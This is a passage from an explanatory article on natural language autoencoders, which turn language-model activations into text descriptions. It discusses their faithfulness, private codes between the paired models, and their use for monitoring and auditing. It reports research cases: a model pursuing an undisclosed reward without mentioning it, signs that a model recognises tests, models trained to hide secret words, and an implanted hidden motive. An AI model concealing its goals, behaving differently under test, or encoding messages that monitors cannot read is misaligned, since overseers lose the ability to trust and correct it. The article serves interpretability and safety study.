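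Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the method can't currently show the geometry of a representation or the procedure a model follows. Even a description that gave the right count for the length of a line would leave out the curve on which Haiku represents that count and the attention heads that compare it with the line width.

### A text can identify an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that what the text says about it is true. They imagine a description which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". Those words may be enough for the rebuilding model to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the part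 about bad news, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction score.

"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin. A score that measures only whether the text leads back to Texas does not rank the first description above the second. Intervening on the model, for example by suppressing "Texas", can test the explanation.

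This argument is about what the score can prove and doesn't show that the descriptions are usually wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a version of the argument on a released pair for Qwen2.5 7B. The rebuilding model never has to choose between a true and a false description of an activation during training, so Denamganaï expected the texts to identify their activations without favoring true claims over similar false ones.

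To measure this, Denamganaï had the rebuilding model convert competing descriptions into activations and checked which came closest to the original activations. The correct description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval for that figure runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

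The geometry explains why such a small edit has so little effect. The rebuilt activation already misses the original by 22 degrees, and changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees in a nearly perpendicular direction. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough at these angles, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

That is an increase of 0.06 degrees, the same as the average Denamganaï measured for false claims. Substituting a description of another conversation adds almost 24 degrees. A light rewording that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, so the score penalizes rewording more than a false claim in the original wording.

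The 60.2% figure assumes that the unedited description is true, which Denamganaï acknowledges is a strong assumption. But these descriptions contain many false claims. If the text wrongly mentioned trademarks, changing "trademark" to "copyright" would replace one false claim with another, and there would be no reason to expect the original to win. The true ability to tell right claims from wrong ones could therefore be better than 60.2% suggests. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model was planning or computing.

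### What happens when researchers edit the claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) had already used a similar test in July. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in another pair's descriptions of Qwen2.5 7B with a false alternative. This clearly worsened the reconstruction for about 2% of the claims.

That figure is a lower bound, because the reconstruction is not very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the true share were several times higher, most of the specific claims would have little effect on the score. The score changed little under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject.

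The false details are only partly the result of how the describing model writes. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the general subject, so many of the details were probably not there to describe. The describing model still writes fluent, specific prose, so it makes up the missing details.

Dingeto also found a more worrying problem in small models trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation is known. In all five standard training runs, the describing and rebuilding models developed private codes. In an invented example, the text might mention a mirror whenever the story contains a key, because the rebuilding model has learned that "mirror" means a key. When Dingeto switched to a separately trained rebuilding model, true claims still helped it rebuild the activations, but the false wording mostly did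 not.

The released pairs for larger models show little sign of such codes. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions, and the typical rewording moved the rebuilt activation by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's activation. This agrees with the French translation test, but neither result rules out codes in future pairs that are trained more.

### Starting from false descriptions

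In another experiment, researchers tested whether joint training can correct a bad warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train two pairs for Qwen2.5 7B, one starting from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then checked the claims in the descriptions against the original text.

| Starting summaries | FVE after training | True claims before joint training | True claims after |
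|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second pair rebuilt activations almost as well as the first even though more than 99% of its claims were false. Joint training made the first pair's descriptions less accurate, but the rate of false claims in the descriptions for Claude models stayed about the same.

A likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A pair trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims may also help if they are false in a consistent way that the rebuilding model can learn to interpret.

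In a milder version, the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary. Joint training removed it completely within the first 100 of roughly 780 steps. Training therefore removes wording that doesn't help the reconstruction, but there is no comparable pressure to remove false wording that helps.

The descriptions of Opus 4.6 contain a much larger share of true claims than those of Qwen2.5 7B, a small, older model. But the Opus pair's FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen pair, so comparing FVE between models is a poor way to judge which descriptions are more accurate.

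### Evidence from outside the score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use other evidence besides reconstruction. In one experiment, they told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited descriptions of the activation at the end of the instructions, changing "rewarded" to "penalized". They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, took the difference, and added it to the model's activation at that point.

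The model answered with odd numbers more often after this edit than when the researchers added a random direction of the same kind. The edit is more informative than changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a couplet, because "mouse" could have directly promoted that word in the output. Here the edited words described a reward, and the model's choice of number changed. The setup is fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

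Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice but question the researchers' description of it as a belief about the reward. It could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs. They raise the same objection to claims that a model recognizes tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. A state that tracks artificial-looking prompts would produce the same difference without being a belief about testing. Steering shows that the text identifies something the model uses, but more specific experiments are needed to choose between these labels.

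Other results show that the descriptions do more than repeat the input. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models fine-tuned to hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They gave the models the same prompts, none of which contained these words. The descriptions named a model's own secret word at 12 to 25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

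Arithmetic on activations also changes the descriptions in the expected way. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had the describing model write about the result. At the word's own position, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word, and almost none named the subtracted word. The describing model had trained only on single activations, so it seems to have learned a fairly systematic mapping from directions to words.

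The method can also lead researchers to explanations they can check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. In a separate exercise, Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model with an implanted hidden motive, but not the data used to implant it. The auditor identified the motive 12 to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% with other tools.

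### Reducing the false claims

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) introduced tests of whether descriptions help with auditing. One test covers facts that Qwen3 8B seems to represent but can't report well, such as when a book was written or an essay writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. In these cases, the descriptions revealed an internal category that didn't appear in the model's stated answer.

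They also gave their describing model activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations at earlier tokens. After the usual 500 rounds of training, they added 50 more in which Claude rewarded claims that were true of the text or its likely continuation and penalized false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on the other tests, except that the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts the researchers injected.

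Rewarding accuracy throughout training worked less well. The model made fewer false claims, but largely because it became vague. For example, one passage announced gift cards for the winner of an event and honors for students who had completed three years of Korean classes. The ordinary description included an invented student organization at Berkeley, while the description produced with accuracy training throughout began with an "academic event or presentation announcement". Keeping the extra training short avoided most of this vagueness.

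More training of the usual kind doesn't always help either. Every evaluation improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a math problem, even as the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

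Accuracy training answers only part of the objection from Šekrst and Geld. Claude can check whether a passage mentions gift cards, but it can't check whether the model was planning a rhyme or trying to avoid detection, so the scoring instructions exclude claims about the model's inner state. Training on checkable claims might also make these claims more reliable, but the study doesn't test that.

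Free text also shifts some of the work from building a vocabulary to reading the descriptions. The released describing models write about 130 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation produces about 130,000 tokens. Auditors may not need most of that text. On three of their four datasets, Torrielli and colleagues described only 5% of token positions, chosen by their place in the chat format, and achieved about 96% of the success rate they got from describing every position. Success required only one description of the threat the auditor was looking for, which is much less demanding than a complete translation.

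Anthropic's researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that turning activations into text is proving easier than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already bases some monitors for its deployed models on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
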